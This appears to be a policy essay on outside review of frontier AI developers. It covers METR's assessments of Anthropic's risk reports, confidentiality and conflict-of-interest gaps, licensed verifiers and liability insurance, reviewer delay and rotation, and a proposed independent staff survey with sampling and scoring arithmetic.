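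Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since publishing a method for faster AI research could add to the dangers the report describes. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's interpretation of it, as they previously had to trust the company's.

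A second outside team could reduce that problem by reading the redacted evidence and stating whether it agrees with METR. A neutral person, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle disputes over redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version.

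OpenAI's published contract excerpts are stricter. They define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows researchers to publish results from publicly released versions. An assessor who found a serious flaw in an unreleased early version might therefore need OpenAI's approval to describe it, even after a later version was released. Companies replace their models within months, so two years is a long time to wait.

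### How evaluators disclose conflicts

METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Gyges quotes a passage in which METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

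Critics also worry about evaluators' beliefs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members are often concerned about AI catastrophe. Such ties could bias an evaluator in ways that a list of shareholdings would not reveal, by making them too trusting of like-minded staff at a developer or too ready to see danger in a model.

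The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set a common standard for independent evaluations with AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its rules leave large gaps. They cover current employment but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. They require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and friends and relatives receive too little attention.

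Some of these gaps are easy to close. An evaluator could declare job offers as they arrive and wait a year before working for a company it has reviewed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Donors' stakes are harder to trace when money passes through several foundations, but an evaluator can at least ask its largest donors what stakes they hold.

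Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because evaluators can't declare their hope of returning and then give it up. Only a guaranteed term of access would help. If Anthropic promised METR two years of access, revocable only for a security breach, METR could publish an unwelcome finding in the first month without risking its access for the other 23.

### What happens to an adverse finding

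METR's November review may have influenced Anthropic's decision five days later to accept that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but the published terms did not oblige the company to respond. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models.

An assessor who finds something alarming may have nobody to tell except the developer. The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts allow disclosures that the law or a court requires, but they contain no exception for an assessor who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily. Other clauses or whistleblower laws might permit such a warning, but an assessor shouldn't have to hire a lawyer to find out. An agreement could name a government office that the assessor may always contact.

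A developer could also promise to answer every adverse finding in public within, say, 30 days, and fix the problem or explain why not. OpenAI did something similar for the recommendations on gpt-oss. An answer may not be enough for the most serious findings. If a reviewer concludes that the evidence does not support releasing a model, the developer could commit to delaying the release until its board has seen the full report and voted on whether to proceed. Only a government could make such a delay compulsory.

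### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Several American proposals would give private reviewers a legal role. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the state would set safety outcomes and license private, independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. Supporters argue that legislators don't understand AI well enough to write detailed rules, and that competition would lead verifiers to keep their technical standards up to date. The table also includes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which uses outside evaluators but doesn't license them.

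| Rule or proposal | Status | Who selects the reviewer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Law enacted in spring 2026 | Typically the developer, from up to five organisations that the state may approve | Certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully shield it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in the House in July 2026 | Typically the developer, from licensed organisations | The largest developers would have to retain auditors, who report to federal overseers |
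| California's SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | Typically the developer, from accredited organisations | Would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | The developer | Helps signatories show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |

Signatories of the European code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, for example when the developer's information is insufficient. This is the only one of these rules that clearly takes the choice of reviewer away from the developer.

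Licensing sets a minimum standard but doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed verifier. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe developer, and they judge independently. If the state picks one at random, the unsafe developer passes 20% of the time. If the developer can find out in advance how each would decide, it passes whenever at least one would pass it, which is 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Preliminary meetings and past decisions would give developers only part of that information, so the real figure would be between 20% and 67%. Connecticut could keep its five verifiers and remove most of this problem by assigning them to developers itself.

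The AI Frontiers article favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that inspects a developer too leniently loses its own money. If a developer needs $1 billion of cover and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it, the expected cost is $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3%, the expected cost is $30 million, and an insurer that charged only $10 million would lose $20 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for competent reviewers and listen to bad news, even though the developer chose it.

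This works best for harms that are fairly common, that courts can trace to a company, and that an insurer can afford. An insurer with $1 billion at stake loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Yet most of METR's reviews are about the largest disasters. Insurers also have little past data on such events, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle that question quickly. Insurance would be a useful addition to outside review of chatbots, medical tools and coding agents, but a weak substitute for it where the concern is loss of control.

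### People, secrets, cost, delay and friendship

There are few qualified reviewers. Gyges mentions that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each had four such assessments a year, the work would occupy about 12 people full time, more than a third of METR's staff. That would be difficult but possible, especially if several organisations shared the work. The range of expertise required is a bigger problem than the number of staff. In its spring review, METR did not look deeply into whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that evaluators hire subcontractors or form consortia to cover such gaps.

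Developers reasonably fear that outsiders will leak their trade secrets. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

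METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Having reviewers work on the developer's own computers reduces the risk further, since the secrets stay on site. Companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Confidentiality is therefore a better reason to control access than to refuse it, and it hardly applies to material such as the wording of a staff survey.

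The direct cost is small for a leading developer. Even at an assumed $500,000 a year for each full-time evaluator, 27 person-weeks cost about $300,000. The developer's employees also have to find data and answer questions, and their time may matter more than the money to a company racing its competitors. The cost would be a much larger burden for a small developer, which is one reason the FRONTIER Act's requirement would apply only to the largest.

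Delay is a more serious objection. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March, after Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR published its view of the mid-July models in early November, 16 weeks after the cut-off. A reviewer who starts when the company publishes will usually judge an old model. Embedded assessors can start earlier because they see the evidence as staff produce it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically once a key assumption stops being true.

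People who spend months inside a company may come to see things its way. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who work in the institutions they oversee. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and have legal power behind them, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Even legal power doesn't prevent deference. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks.

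Rotation is a partial remedy. An evaluator could move its staff between developers every six months and have a colleague who has never worked inside the company check the conclusions. Evidence from cricket gives this some support, since neutral umpires influenced home umpires most when the two had not worked together before. Rotation loses knowledge, because a new assessor needs weeks to learn where the data is, so it makes sense to replace people one at a time. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

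### A staff survey run by an outsider

Some reviews can be done without an eleven-week stay. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 could have been much more informative if an outsider had run it. Employees would still have supplied the knowledge, and Anthropic would have given up control of only the questions, the sample and the answers.

The outsider would write the questions first and publish them with the results. The outsider would describe the job concretely, such as taking over a loosely defined project for six weeks, and then ask for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the model could do it within three months with modest improvements to its tools. The form would not mention safety tiers or the company's expectations. Anthropic could correct factual errors in the draft, and the outsider would publish every change it requested.

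A separate question about acceleration would ask people for things they can observe, such as the longest task they gave the model in the past week without having to correct it. It would not ask them how much faster the model makes them.

The outsider then chooses the sample at random, so that managers can't add enthusiasts or leave out sceptics. Suppose 1,000 employees do technical work. The company gives the outsider the full list, with each person's hours of use of the model, and the outsider draws 150 names. If 120 people answer and none believes the model could do the job, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of staff who believe it could is about 2.5%, compared with about 17% for a unanimous survey of 16. The 30 who didn't answer could still matter. If all of them believed the model could do the job, they would make up 20% of the sample, so the outsider would try hard to raise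 the response rate and would report it.

The answers go straight to the outsider and the company sees only totals, so employees would have less reason to worry about how a frightening answer might look to their manager. Suppose 80 people give a probability of 1%, 30 give 5% and ten give 40%. On the original form, all 120 would have ticked the same box. With percentages, the average is 5.25%, and readers can see that ten people are far more worried than the rest. Those ten may have misunderstood the question, or they may have seen the model do something the others haven't.

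To find out, the outsider would contact all ten and a random 20 of the other 110, using the same written script. If two of those 20 had imagined a much harder job than the question described and now raised their estimate, that would suggest about 11 of the 110 had made the same mistake. The outsider would report the first and second answers and count any missing answer as missing. If Anthropic's survey had followed these rules, readers would have known about its missing answer from the start.

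None of this would show whether the staff were right. The outsider could test their judgement by choosing ten real research tasks that the model had not yet tried and asking each person how likely it was to complete each one. The company would then run the tasks while the outsider watched. A common score for such forecasts is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, so lower scores are better. If the model completed four of the ten tasks, someone who gave every task a 10% chance would score 0.33, while someone who said 50% each time would score 0.25. If most of the staff scored above 0.25 because they had underestimated the model, their low estimates on the main question would deserve little trust.

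At half an hour each, 120 answers would take 60 hours of staff time. The outsider's follow-up calls and the company's runs of the tasks would add a few days. Anthropic could have done all this in the two or three weeks before releasing the model. The survey would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor, so the outsider could publish the questions, totals and follow-ups without redactions.
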